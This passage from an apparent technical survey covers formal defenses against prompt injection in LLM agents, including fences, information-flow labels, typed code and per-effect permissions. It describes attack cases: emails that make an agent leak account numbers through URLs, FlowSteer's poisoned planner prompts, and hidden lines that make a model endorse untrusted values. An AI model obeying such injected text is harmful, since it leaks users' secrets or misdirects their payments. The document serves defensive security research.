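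Some tasks are even harder because nobody can list the possible courses of action in advance. Costa and colleagues mention the request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, which might contain anything. Willison's request about Julia's email is much easier because the assistant only has to *add* her action items to a list, and a single call can do that whatever the items are.

Data-dependent tasks are common in some domains. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for agents, and found that 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks were data-dependent, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions.

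### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

A fixed plan specifies which calls the agent should make, but the model that carries out a step may still attempt others if it can reach the tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows what is needed to make such attempts harmless, and proves the results in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

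Useful agents often violate noninterference, a property from the 1980s that would be the obvious standard. Applied to an agent, it requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. But to do its job, an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free hours has to reveal the calendar to anyone who asks, including attackers.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a *reference agent*, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but uses a model that never obeys untrusted text. A monitor is ordinary code that allows or refuses each tool call according to a policy. The agent is *relatively secure* if injections can reveal only what the reference agent could also be made to reveal.

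To state this exactly, give each run r three lists: the secrets Sec(r) that it reads, the texts Act(r) that the attacker supplies, and the observations Obs(r) that the attacker makes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

    Sec(r₁) = σ₁,  Sec(r₂) = σ₂,
    Act(r₁) = Act(r₂),  Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The attacker sends the same texts in both runs but sees different things, and so can tell σ₁ from σ₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair it leaks, the reference agent has two runs that leak the same pair, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent different texts from those it sends the agent.

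That last allowance makes the definition fit ordinary assistants. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model obeys. Dongol counts this as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, the agent is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send it.

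The allowance weakens the definition. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret number and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole number. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers some guess would have told them apart, even though the attacker learned in one message what might have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol defines a stricter, uniform version that rules this out by letting the reference agent's inputs depend only on the attacker's texts, not on the secrets. The theorem below also holds for the stricter version.

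The proofs assume that the attacker controls the model's behavior, including which texts it treats as instructions and at which steps it obeys them. They therefore hold no matter how well the model was trained. Under this assumption, marking untrusted text and asking the model to ignore instructions in it provides no guaranteed protection, because the attacker may choose a model that ignores the marks.

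### The fence theorem

Dongol studies a remedy called a *fence*, a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools from the agent from a given moment on. For example, an agent might look up Alice's account number, read an email and show her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number and points to the attacker's site. Without a fence, the model fetches the address and the attacker reads the number in the site's log. If the monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email, it refuses the call even if the model requests it.

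Dongol proves that a fence makes the agent relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- The monitor withdraws the tools at the first untrusted read, and nothing gives them back afterwards.
- The withdrawn tools include every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- Each time the model obeys an instruction, it makes a single call and does not run a whole program of the attacker's.
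- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the moment at which it obeys can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier refusals.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing and not the refused calls.
- The run comes to an end. For agents that may run forever, the result still holds if the model cannot go on obeying forever.

The definition also misses leaks that show up only in the number of messages the attacker receives, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. The theorem assumes that no tool call or read bypasses the monitor, and it makes several other assumptions about how the agent is deployed.

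The proof compares the agent with the reference agent on the same inputs. Before the first untrusted read, there are no injected instructions to follow, so the two behave identically. After it, whenever the model makes an injected call, the monitor blocks the call with no visible effect, so the reference agent can wait. When the agent returns to its plan, both take the same step and get the same response from the monitor. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both agents, with or without the injections.

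The moment of withdrawal is critical. In three of Dongol's examples the agent has a tool for sending messages, and the plan itself decides when to give it up by calling a lock:

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late | read email, read secret, lock | the secret, sent just before the lock |
| Middle | read email, lock, read secret | whatever was already in the agent's memory |
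| Early | lock, read email, read secret | nothing |

Fixing the calls after the agent reads the email is a mistake, even if the agent has not yet read the secret. The agent usually has some information before it starts, such as data from an earlier session, and the model may follow the email's instructions at any point after reading it. Even one step between reading the email and fixing the calls is enough for this to happen.

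Restoring the tools requires just as much care. If an agent handles emails one at a time and regains its sending tool at the start of each round, the first email is still in the model's context during the second round, and the model can then follow instructions in it. Dongol therefore restores the tools only in a new model session whose context contains no earlier untrusted text.

### Costs and exclusions

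The monitor can't distinguish an injected call from a planned one, so a fence blocks both. The invoice assistant has to read the email to get the amount before it can pay, so a fence on `pay` and `send` would prevent it from paying any invoices.

Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't pay either. Even a monitor that refuses every call passes the test, so whether the agent still does its job has to be checked separately. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan deliberately sends a report to an outsider, and an injection leaks the same report through a web address. While the plan can send the report, the injection leaks nothing extra. If only the sending tool is removed, the report can get out only through the injection, so the agent fails the test.

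The user can approve particular calls after the read, but the invoice assistant doesn't need the fence to stop injected calls, because the only model that reads the email has no tools. An attacker can only corrupt that model's answer. Dongol shows that a corrupted answer can also leak data. If the quarantined model receives the user's private notes along with the email, it can copy the notes into an answer that the plan then sends out. The assistant's extraction model receives only the email, so it has no secret to copy. Limiting the model to its declared inputs prevents this leak without stopping the payment, which a fence could not do.

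The theorem does not cover hijacking, which is its biggest omission for anyone with money at stake. Relative security concerns what attackers learn, and an injection that pays a thief a round sum may reveal nothing about the user. A fence that withdraws the payment tool would refuse such a call, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem also does not cover a planned payment with a false amount.

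Dongol also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call. In Dongol's model, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and outside text arrives through separate reads. A search engine, by contrast, replies to the query it receives. An attacker who runs one sees the query, which may contain the user's data, and can tailor the reply to it. Agents whose LLM chooses every call as it goes are also out of scope, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. Finally, Dongol assumes that the planner is trustworthy.

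### When the attack is in the prompt

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes the user's prompt contains no untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users sometimes paste in text from an attacker's website without realising what it contains, and that plan-then-execute offers no protection against this. For example, a user who writes "please deal with this" above a pasted invoice has put untrusted text into the prompt from which the planner writes its plan.

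*FLOWSTEER* (Li, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack made through the prompt. The attack targets systems in which a planner splits a task among several models, decides which of them pass their work to which, and combines the results. The attacker can only add text to the user's task. To choose that text, Li and colleagues first study how a system handles the clean task, disturbing one subtask at a time to see which most influences the final answer. They then write a false argument that fits this subtask, in an authoritative tone, and add advice on how to organise the work, to make the planner connect the steps in a way that lets the falsehood spread.

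Li and colleagues tested this on 108 analytical tasks, and another model judged whether the final answer matched the attacker's goal. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain misleading argument succeeded in 30% of cases and FlowSteer in 66%. They had designed FlowSteer by studying only GPT-4o-mini, but it also succeeded in 52% to 64% of cases with three other models, compared with 12% to 15% for the plain argument.

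Checking the work after planning helped little, which makes sense because a plan built on a false premise can look entirely normal. ARGUS and G-Safeguard, two defenses that inspect the finished workflow or the messages in it, lowered the attack success rate from 66% to 61% and 64%, respectively. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks, the rate rose from 64% to 73% under both, although ARGUS cut it sharply on a second set of tasks. Li and colleagues did better with FlowGuard, which has a model rewrite the prompt before planning. The model separates the user's goal from instructions about method and claims about the facts, then tones down the instructions and claims. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the attack success rate to 35%, which is still far too high for any system that can move money.

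I would be wrong to read these numbers as the rate at which attackers can rewrite an agent's plan.

The experiments measure false final answers, not harmful tool calls, and the false argument seems to cause most of those answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the argument succeeded in 57% of cases on its own and in 66% when combined with advice on organising the steps. The advice did not raise the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and with Qwen 3.5 Flash, advice about randomly chosen connections worked better than the advice Li and colleagues had selected. The experiments are good evidence that a poisoned prompt leads to poisoned results, but weaker evidence that attackers can reliably shape the graph.

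Even so, the objection applies to any agent whose planner reads pasted text. The natural response is to give the planner only what the user typed, and to store anything pasted, forwarded or attached in a variable that the planner can refer to by name but not read. This works when the interface can tell typed text from the rest, which is easy for an attachment but hard for a paragraph pasted into the middle of a message.

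A graph that a developer wrote in advance is much less exposed. The invoice assistant's graph takes only a supplier's name from the user's request, and no text pasted into the request can add a step or connect the email to the account number. The pasted text could still supply the wrong name, so the assistant should take the name from a field the user fills in, or show it to the user before looking up the account.

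## Labelling data and checking it at each tool call

A fixed plan determines which calls an agent makes, but an email can still supply their arguments, such as the account number in a payment. To prevent this, the agent can label every value while it runs, and a monitor can check the labels just before each call. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that works this way.

### The label lattice

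Labels need an order and a way to combine. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because putting trusted data among untrusted data does no harm. For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret. In Denning's rule, the combined label is the *join* ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, the lowest label that both ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ may flow to. A set of labels with such an order and joins is a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice).

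FIDES gives each value a pair of labels, one for integrity and one for confidentiality, and joins the two parts separately:

    (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

The supplier register might be labelled (trusted, secret) and a web page (untrusted, public). Data may not flow from either one to the other, and any text that draws on both is labelled (untrusted, secret).

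If the confidentiality half is a set of permitted readers instead, a label moves up the order as the set shrinks.

### Tracking labels through the agent loop

Let ℓₜ be the label of the whole conversation at turn t. The conversation starts with only the developer's instructions and the user's request, so ℓ₀ is (trusted, public). Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The model's output takes the label ℓₜ, which is the join of the labels of everything in its prompt.
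2. If the output requests a call f(x₁, …, xₙ), the choice of tool and every argument take that label too.
3. The monitor checks the labels against a policy. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives a message about the refusal so that it can try something else.
4. If the tool runs, its result takes the join of the labels of f, of x₁ to xₙ, and of all stored data that the tool may read. Everything the tool may write gets the same label.
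5. The program appends the result to the conversation, so ℓₜ₊₁ is ℓₜ joined with the result's label.

Because of step 4, stored data keeps its label. If the agent saves a note while its conversation is untrusted, the note is still untrusted when the agent reads it a week later.

The conversation's label can only rise. If the invoice assistant runs as an ordinary loop, every tool-call argument after Acme's email is therefore labelled untrusted, even if the email is harmless. When the model looks up "Acme" in the register, both the name and the account number that the register returns count as untrusted. Looking up the supplier before reading the email doesn't help, because the account number still passes through the model before it reaches `pay`.

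Labels are reliable only if the tools that attach them are. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most defenses assume honest tools, while users of open systems such as OpenClaw install add-on skills written by strangers. The paper cites an audit of 42,447 skills, which found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A malicious mailbox tool could mark an email as trusted or secretly copy the mailbox to another server, and no rule about labels would stop it.

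Honest developers can get labels wrong too. For their experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the test suite used it. This allows a clean comparison, but the labels fit the attacks because they were derived from them. The developer of a real mailbox tool has no list of future attacks, so they should mark every field that a sender can write as untrusted.

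### Hiding results in variables

FIDES keeps the conversation's label low by hiding some tool results from the planner behind variable names. Tools return structured records, and each field can carry its own label. FIDES compares each field's label with ℓₜ. If adding the field to the conversation would not raise the conversation's label, the planner sees the value. Otherwise, FIDES stores the value and its label under a new variable name and shows the planner only the name.

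For an invoice email, the planner might receive the arrival time, which the mail server wrote, alongside the variables `#read_mailbox_0.subject` and `#read_mailbox_0.body`. The conversation remains trusted. The planner can query the quarantined model for the amount, and FIDES labels the answer with the join of the conversation's label and the labels of all variables in the query. The answer is therefore untrusted and goes into another variable.

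When the planner later writes the payment call, FIDES swaps in the stored values and their labels. So a trusted call can have one trusted argument and one untrusted argument. This never happens in the ordinary loop, where everything the model writes has the same label.

The policy check is still needed when text is hidden in variables, because the planner has a tool that reveals a variable's contents. Revealing the email raises the conversation's label, which is harmless as long as a monitor blocks the payment. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 21 attacks still succeeded with the policy checks turned off, and none did with them on.

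### Rules for calls and for single arguments

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One covers consequential actions, which correspond to privileged tool calls. The monitor allows such a call only if

    ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ) is trusted

so the choice of tool and all the arguments must be free of untrusted influence. The other covers permitted readers. If a call sends an argument to the people in a set R, and the argument's label permits the readers S, the monitor requires R ⊆ S. Everyone who will receive the data must already have the right to read it.

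The rule about readers prevents an injected instruction from getting a document to anyone who wasn't allowed to see it, but the instruction can still make the agent send messages. Under the rule about trust alone, the agent can still send a secret to an outsider, but only when trusted input led it to, so Costa and colleagues assume the user intended the disclosure.

The rule about trust is too strict for the invoice assistant, because the amount comes from an email and the monitor would refuse every payment. FIDES can set a rule for each argument instead. Leaving out the due-date check for now, the rules might look like this:

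| Part of the call | Where it comes from | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| choice to call `pay` | user's request | trusted | must be trusted |
| account in `pay` | register | trusted | must be trusted |
| amount in `pay` | email | untrusted | needs a deliberate exception |
| choice to call `send` | user's request | trusted | must be trusted |
| recipient in `send` | register | trusted | must be trusted |
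| body in `send` | fixed text and amount | untrusted | may be untrusted, if the recipient may read it |

If a planner takes the account number from the email, the number is untrusted and the monitor blocks the payment, however the email is worded. It also blocks the payment if the planner looks up the account in the register using a name from the email, because the result is untrusted when the name is.

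The due-date check complicates the table because it lets the email influence whether the assistant pays at all. The developer must deliberately accept some untrusted influence on both that decision and the amount.

The rule about readers can block legitimate calls. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients. If a coworker forwards Acme's invoice to the user, the permitted readers are the coworker and the user. After the assistant pays the invoice, the monitor therefore blocks it from sending Acme a confirmation that contains the amount, even though Acme wrote the invoice.

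An argument that is allowed to be untrusted can also be wrong in ways that can't be detected from its label. Qu and colleagues define a property that flow rules don't cover, which they call *judgment integrity*. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on the user's request q and the untrusted data d, and let δ be added text that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as a sentence in a paper praising its own importance. Judgment integrity requires J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every such δ. If an invoice lists two totals, a persuasive sentence about which one is due could change the amount the agent chooses. The amount has the same label either way, and the agent makes no forbidden call.

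### Looser labels for a model's output

Giving a model's output the labels of its whole prompt is safe but stricter than necessary, because the model may receive ten documents and use only one. Costa and colleagues mention two attempts to improve on this rule, but FIDES uses neither.

Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) look for a subset of the prompt that is enough to produce a similar answer. They then run the model again on only this subset and label the new answer based on it. The new answer cannot copy anything from the dropped documents, because the second run never receives them. But the search used those documents, so an attacker might still influence which documents remain.

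RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues (2025), estimates which inputs influenced the model's output, either from the model's attention (the internal weights that link each output token to earlier ones) or by asking another model. If the estimate misses a document that influenced the answer, the answer is labelled as more trustworthy than it should be. This gives attackers a reason to write text that steers the model without the estimate detecting its influence. Such methods let the agent make more calls, but the safety of those calls depends on how accurate the estimate remains under attack.

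### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Even strict labels do not specify what an agent with a perfect monitor guarantees. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the user's stored data, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if they have the same public data but may have different secrets.

In this notation, *noninterference* requires that whenever d₁ ≈ d₂, running the agent on each of them gives publicly identical results.

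*Explicit secrecy* is weaker. When the agent runs on d₁, it takes a path, which is a sequence of steps and tool calls. Let g be the function that describes what this path does to stored data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ ≈ d₁. Because the path stays fixed while the secrets vary, the definition covers values that the calls pass along but not the choice of path.

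Suppose an agent posts "yes" in a public channel if the user's bank balance exceeds $10,000, and otherwise posts nothing. Each path, once taken, does the same thing whatever the balance is, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. But it violates noninterference, because anyone watching the channel learns whether the user has more than $10,000.

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after a call that may read a secret. They add that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, have made the same compromise. Their proof treats the model as a deterministic function and leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

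The compromise is reasonable for an agent that makes a handful of calls, where the choice of path reveals little. It is much weaker for an agent that writes programs. Garby and colleagues note that leaks through control flow can be made efficient, and a loop that branches on each bit could copy out an entire password without passing it directly. They also show that Costa and colleagues were too pessimistic about the alternative. The agent built by Garby and colleagues runs under a form of noninterference and completes about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policies off, although it needs some deliberate exceptions to do so.

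### The LLMbda calculus

LLMbda, the language in which Garby and colleagues wrote that agent, is a lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. Every value in it has the form ℓ:v, a label and a plain value. The conversation with the model has a label as well, and a program can manage the conversation with a few operations:

- `@e` sends the value of e to the model and returns the model's response. Sending raises the conversation's label to its join with the label of e.
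- `fork e` saves the conversation, runs e, then restores the saved conversation and returns the value of e with its label.
- `clear` empties the conversation.
- `assert ℓ e` stops the program unless the label of e may flow to ℓ.

The quarantined model of the earlier designs then takes one line, which is roughly

    quarantine p = fork (clear; @p)

When the invoice assistant calls this with the text of an email, `fork` sets aside the main conversation and `clear` gives the model an empty one. The email makes this temporary conversation untrusted, so the answer is untrusted too. The program then discards the temporary conversation and returns to the main one, which is as trusted as before.

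Responses can also be code. The interpreter parses each response as a program in the same language and runs it under the label of the conversation that produced it. Code from an untrusted conversation can therefore produce only untrusted values. If that code calls `pay`, an `assert` inside the function stops the payment.

This strictness caused trouble when the agent retried a failed plan, because adding the error message to the conversation gave the next plan the labels of whatever caused the error. Garby and colleagues avoided this with a practice phase, in which the agent tests its plan on artificial data that is safe to trust and runs it on real data only once it works.

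#### What the theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues proved that all LLMbda programs, including those that run generated code, satisfy *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The guarantee is "probabilistic" because it compares the probabilities of outcomes, not because it holds only most of the time. A model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a single pair of runs proves little. Suppose two inputs look the same to an observer who sees all data up to some label. For programs that always finish, the observer must see each outcome with exactly the same probability on both inputs.

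"Termination-insensitive" means that hidden data may influence whether the program finishes. A program may fail to finish because it runs forever or because a label check stops it. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of outcome q on the two inputs. Each set adds up to less than 1 if the program sometimes fails to finish. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists with

    μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

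Suppose an agent posts "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 for one value of a secret, and the reverse for the other value. Then ω would have to be at least 0.9 for both outcomes, which adds up to at least 1.8, so the theorem rules this agent out. Suppose instead that the agent always posts "done" for one value, but for the other it stops half the time without posting anything. Setting ω("done") = 1 satisfies the condition, so the theorem permits this agent, even though the absence of a post reveals information about the secret.

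Garby and colleagues also bound how much a run can leak by not finishing. The statistical distance between the two sets of outcomes, ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. In the "done" example, both are 0.25. The bound applies to a single run, so an attacker who can trigger repeated runs may learn more each time.

The proof uses a modified version of program execution that skips a computation and returns an empty value whenever the computation's label rises above what the observer is allowed to see. The modified version therefore behaves identically on two inputs that look the same to the observer. It also produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program, because it skips computations that might have failed to finish. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω for both inputs.

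The theorems apply directly to the interpreter that calls the model, so there is no separate, unproved implementation. But the developer still has to label the sources correctly and put the checks in the right functions. The proofs also assume that all data sources are part of the program, and that the model's answers depend only on the conversation and chance. A model service that remembered earlier conversations would violate the second assumption.

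### Enforcing the rules with types

FIDES and LLMbda find a violation only when the agent reaches it, possibly after the agent has made other calls. A type checker examines a program before it runs. Two groups have used type checking to control agents that write code, with quite different results for untrusted data.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use Haskell, a language in which a function's type reveals whether it can do anything besides compute a result. Their system, TypeGuard (since renamed Elba), asks the model for a program of a given type, checks the program and runs it only if the check succeeds. If the type is a plain integer, the program can't touch a file or the network at all. Otherwise the developer supplies a library of permitted operations. For the invoice assistant, it might contain

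    register :: Name -> PayIO (Trusted Account)
    pay      :: Trusted Account -> Amount -> PayIO

where `::` means "has the type" and `PayIO` marks programs that may use only this library. The library hides the means of creating a `Trusted Account`, so the only way to get one is to call `register`. A program that passes an account number from an email to `pay` fails the check, and no tool runs.

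These types do not catch a lookup that uses a name from the email, because `register` accepts any name and always returns a trusted account. FIDES would catch it by joining labels. With these types, the developer has to notice the problem and change the input type of `register` to `Trusted Name`.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on bibliographies, where the type of an entry guaranteed that it came from a real database. None of 925 citations was wrong, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. They also proved that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs still holds when the programs call a model. The proof replaces each such call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks its answer and runs it. The theorem holds for any model, but it covers only properties that the types can express.

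TypeGuard also supports labels, but it checks them while the program runs. It uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label for each computation and raises it whenever the computation reads something. If the computation then tries to write somewhere that label isn't allowed to flow, LIO throws an error. The types prevent generated code from bypassing LIO. A program can hand untrusted data to a subagent in a separate computation and get back a sealed, labelled answer without raising its own label. Unlike a quarantined model, the subagent keeps its tools, and LIO blocks only the calls that the subagent's current label rules out. The agent can therefore plan as it reads, but TypeGuard takes about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

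Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3. Their system, TACIT, represents each permission, such as access to a folder or a list of web hosts, as a value called a capability. An experimental feature of Scala, capture checking, records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use. Secret files arrive in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`, and a program can process the contents only with a function that uses no capabilities. If the function tries to write the secret to a file, the compiler rejects the program:

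    secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)   // accepted
    secret.map(s => f.write(s))      // rejected

TACIT treats the model that writes the code as untrusted. When a program prints a secret, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the contents in a separate window. A trusted local model can summarise secret text, and the summary stays in the `Classified` wrapper. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, which included direct requests for passwords and keys, no secret reached the untrusted model's output with the wrapper in use. They exclude leaks through timing or termination. Scala's checks also don't apply to external programs the agent starts.

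This protects secrets well but protects the invoice assistant much less. Odersky and colleagues state that untrusted text can still influence which code the agent writes, as long as the code stays within its capabilities. An agent with permission to pay could therefore obey an email and pay the wrong supplier, unless the developer also gave the account a type that only the register can produce. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same Scala feature to the surrounding program as well as the generated code. The agent gets the permissions in scope where the developer inserts it, so the developer still has to choose those permissions well.

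Type checks work well for rules known in advance, such as requiring an account to come from the register. They work less well for rules that depend on the data, such as who may read a particular email, because the compiler runs before the email arrives. These rules need labels at run time, even in TypeGuard.

### PACE: permissions for each effect

Labels and types don't capture whether the user's request authorised a tool call's effect. If the user asks for one payment to Acme, a second payment to the same account has equally trustworthy arguments. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor that also checks for this authorisation.

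According to one argument, these checks have to happen just before each tool call. For example, two email skills might have identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies, but one comes with instructions to use a fixed template and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message. Reviewing the code won't reveal the difference, and reviewing the instructions can fail if the attacker rewords them. Just before the call, the monitor can examine the actual message.

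PACE works with an ordinary agent loop. It maintains a graph of the data, operations and resources in the session, using the declared inputs and outputs of each tool. When the model requests a call, PACE freezes the arguments and tries to match each one to a value already in the graph. It then makes two checks:

- The path check looks for routes from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and computes the cheapest set of connections that would cut them all. It can cut only connections in the pending call, since earlier calls have already happened. In practice this nearly always means blocking the call.
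- The effect check compares what the call would do with permissions that PACE derives from the user's authenticated request. A permission can limit the resource, the arguments, the budget and the time. No text that the model writes can create a permission or widen one.

For the invoice assistant, the request might yield permission for one payment to Acme's registered account, up to a set amount.

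Li and colleagues proved that if both checks accept a call and PACE carries out the cut, no route in the graph leads from the listed sources to the unsafe effect. They say that this is not noninterference. The proof covers only routes in the graph and excludes text that the model has recomposed, such as an amount written in a new format. It also applies only to a strict version of PACE. All the experiments used another version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, and this can reopen the route.

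The experiments suggest why Li and colleagues loosened the path check. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, the path check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped all the attacks, and the agent completed 64.6% of the tasks. On another test suite, AgentDyn, the path check flagged 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls for a cut, probably because, as in the ordinary loop, almost every call comes after some untrusted text. The measured protection therefore comes mostly from permissions tied to the user's request, while the proof of separated paths applies to a version of PACE that Li and colleagues did not test.

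## Letting untrusted data through on purpose

The amount on Acme's invoice exists only in an email, so the invoice assistant must let some untrusted data through to pay it. Some requests are even harder to restrict. Garby and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send the friend $50. Anyone who can edit the website can then choose who receives the money. Redrawing the graph can't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to use the website's payment details.

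The developer should first check whether a trusted source has the same value. If the company keeps its own purchase orders, the assistant can take the amount from Acme's order and use the email only as a reminder to pay. Otherwise the developer has to make an exception to the label rules by restricting the form of the untrusted value, declaring it trusted, or asking the user.

### Typed answers

In FIDES, the planner can specify the answer type for any query it sends to the quarantined model. In the meeting-request task that Costa and colleagues describe, the query is whether the emails contain a request, and the answer must be yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces the type by limiting the model to tokens that keep the answer valid. Text in an email can still cause the quarantined model to give the wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to the planner.

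If the answer is yes, the planner asks for the date, time and participants, and passes the result to the calendar tool without reading it. The typed answer protects the planner, but whoever wrote the email still controls the event's details and who gets invited.

FIDES orders types by how much information a value can carry:

    yes or no ⊑ one of a list ⊑ free text

A label can also include the data's type, so an answer might be labeled (untrusted, public, yes or no). A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no in a privileged call and still refuse untrusted free text.

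A type with n possible values has a capacity of log₂ n bits. A string of 200 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can therefore convey up to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits. The table lists the capacities of answers that the invoice assistant might use.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity | Worst result of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the invoice is due | 2 | 1 bit | the whole payment leaves today |
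| one of eight expense categories | 8 | 3 bits | a misfiled invoice |
| an amount from $0.00 to $9,999.99 | 1,000,000 | about 20 bits | a payment of $9,999.99 |
| 200 characters for the confirmation | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits | a message of the attacker's choosing |

A one-bit answer that can release a payment is more dangerous than a three-bit answer that can only put an invoice in the wrong folder. If T is the set of values that a type permits and h(v) is the loss when the assistant acts on a false value v, the developer should judge the type's risk by the largest h(v) for any v in T, not by its capacity, log₂ |T|. Low capacity mainly prevents an answer from carrying new instructions or a large amount of stolen data.

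Capacity also adds up over several answers, but the labels don't record the total. Joining two identical labels gives the same label, so a conversation with a hundred untrusted yes-or-no answers can have the same type label as a conversation with one. A planner that asked 1,314 yes-or-no questions could let through as much information as the 200-character string. A developer who relies on the limit therefore needs a separate counter for the whole run.

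According to Dongol, filtering of this kind makes an agent relatively secure, whatever its plan and monitor, if the filter never lets through anything that the model would treat as an instruction. The agent then takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent. Dongol suggests a typed interface as one way to meet this condition, but whether the condition holds depends on the model as well as the filter, since a model that treated every value as an instruction would defeat any filter. A free-text "notes" field would also undo most of the benefit if the planner read it.

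Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most of the AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. Their results therefore don't show how much protection typed answers give against attacks.

This enforcement is already commercially available. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's response follow a schema the developer supplies, which can include a list of permitted options. With such a schema on the edge between the extraction model and the rest of the graph, the invoice assistant would receive only an amount and a date. The schema guarantees only the form of these values, so an amount of $9,000 would still pass if the invoice should have been for $900.

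A typed answer is defensible when the developer can accept the worst value the type permits. For the amount, this means setting a maximum that the email can't change, such as a limit in the user's request. For the due date, it means accepting that a forged email may cause an early payment, or adding another check.

### Endorsement

An endorsement is an explicit decision to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. LLMbda has a construct for this, `endorse`, which returns the same value with a new integrity label. A simplified plan for the invoice might contain:

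    answer = quarantine("Find the total: " + mail)
    amount = endorse(trusted, answer)
    pay(register("Acme").account, amount)

Without the second line, the label check inside `pay` would stop the program. The account comes from the register, so it needs no endorsement, and the rest of the email remains untrusted.

Garby and colleagues prefer LLMbda's `endorse` to the exceptions in FIDES because it is easier to audit. When a FIDES policy admits a small untrusted value, a reviewer examining the run can't tell whether the developer intended the exception or the value is a real leak. In LLMbda, the reviewer can search the program for `endorse` and ask about each use.

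`endorse` changes only the integrity half of a label. An endorsed password is still secret, so a check on who may receive it still applies. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsements can't weaken LLMbda's guarantee about secrets, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker supplies and wherever the program endorses them. They have no such guarantee for integrity, because endorsements are meant to relax integrity restrictions.

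#### Deciding before the agent reads

In Garby and colleagues' agent, the planner writes the endorsements as part of the plan, before the agent reads any untrusted text. An attacker can influence the contents of an endorsed value, but can't choose which values the program endorses. If a model wrote the plan after reading Acme's email, an attacker could use a hidden line in the email to instruct it to take the account number from there and endorse that too, and the check in `pay` would pass.

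LLMbda partly protects against this mistake. Code that a model wrote from an untrusted conversation can produce only untrusted values, so an endorsement in that code has no effect.

But an earlier endorsement can defeat this protection. If the program has already endorsed the whole email, a model that reads the email produces code that counts as trusted, so the endorsements in that code take effect. Garby and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that stamps every endorsed value and doesn't allow anything with a stamp to be endorsed again. Their banking agent never endorses a value derived from an earlier endorsement, so the stricter version wouldn't block any of its actions. They haven't yet formally defined what this version guarantees.

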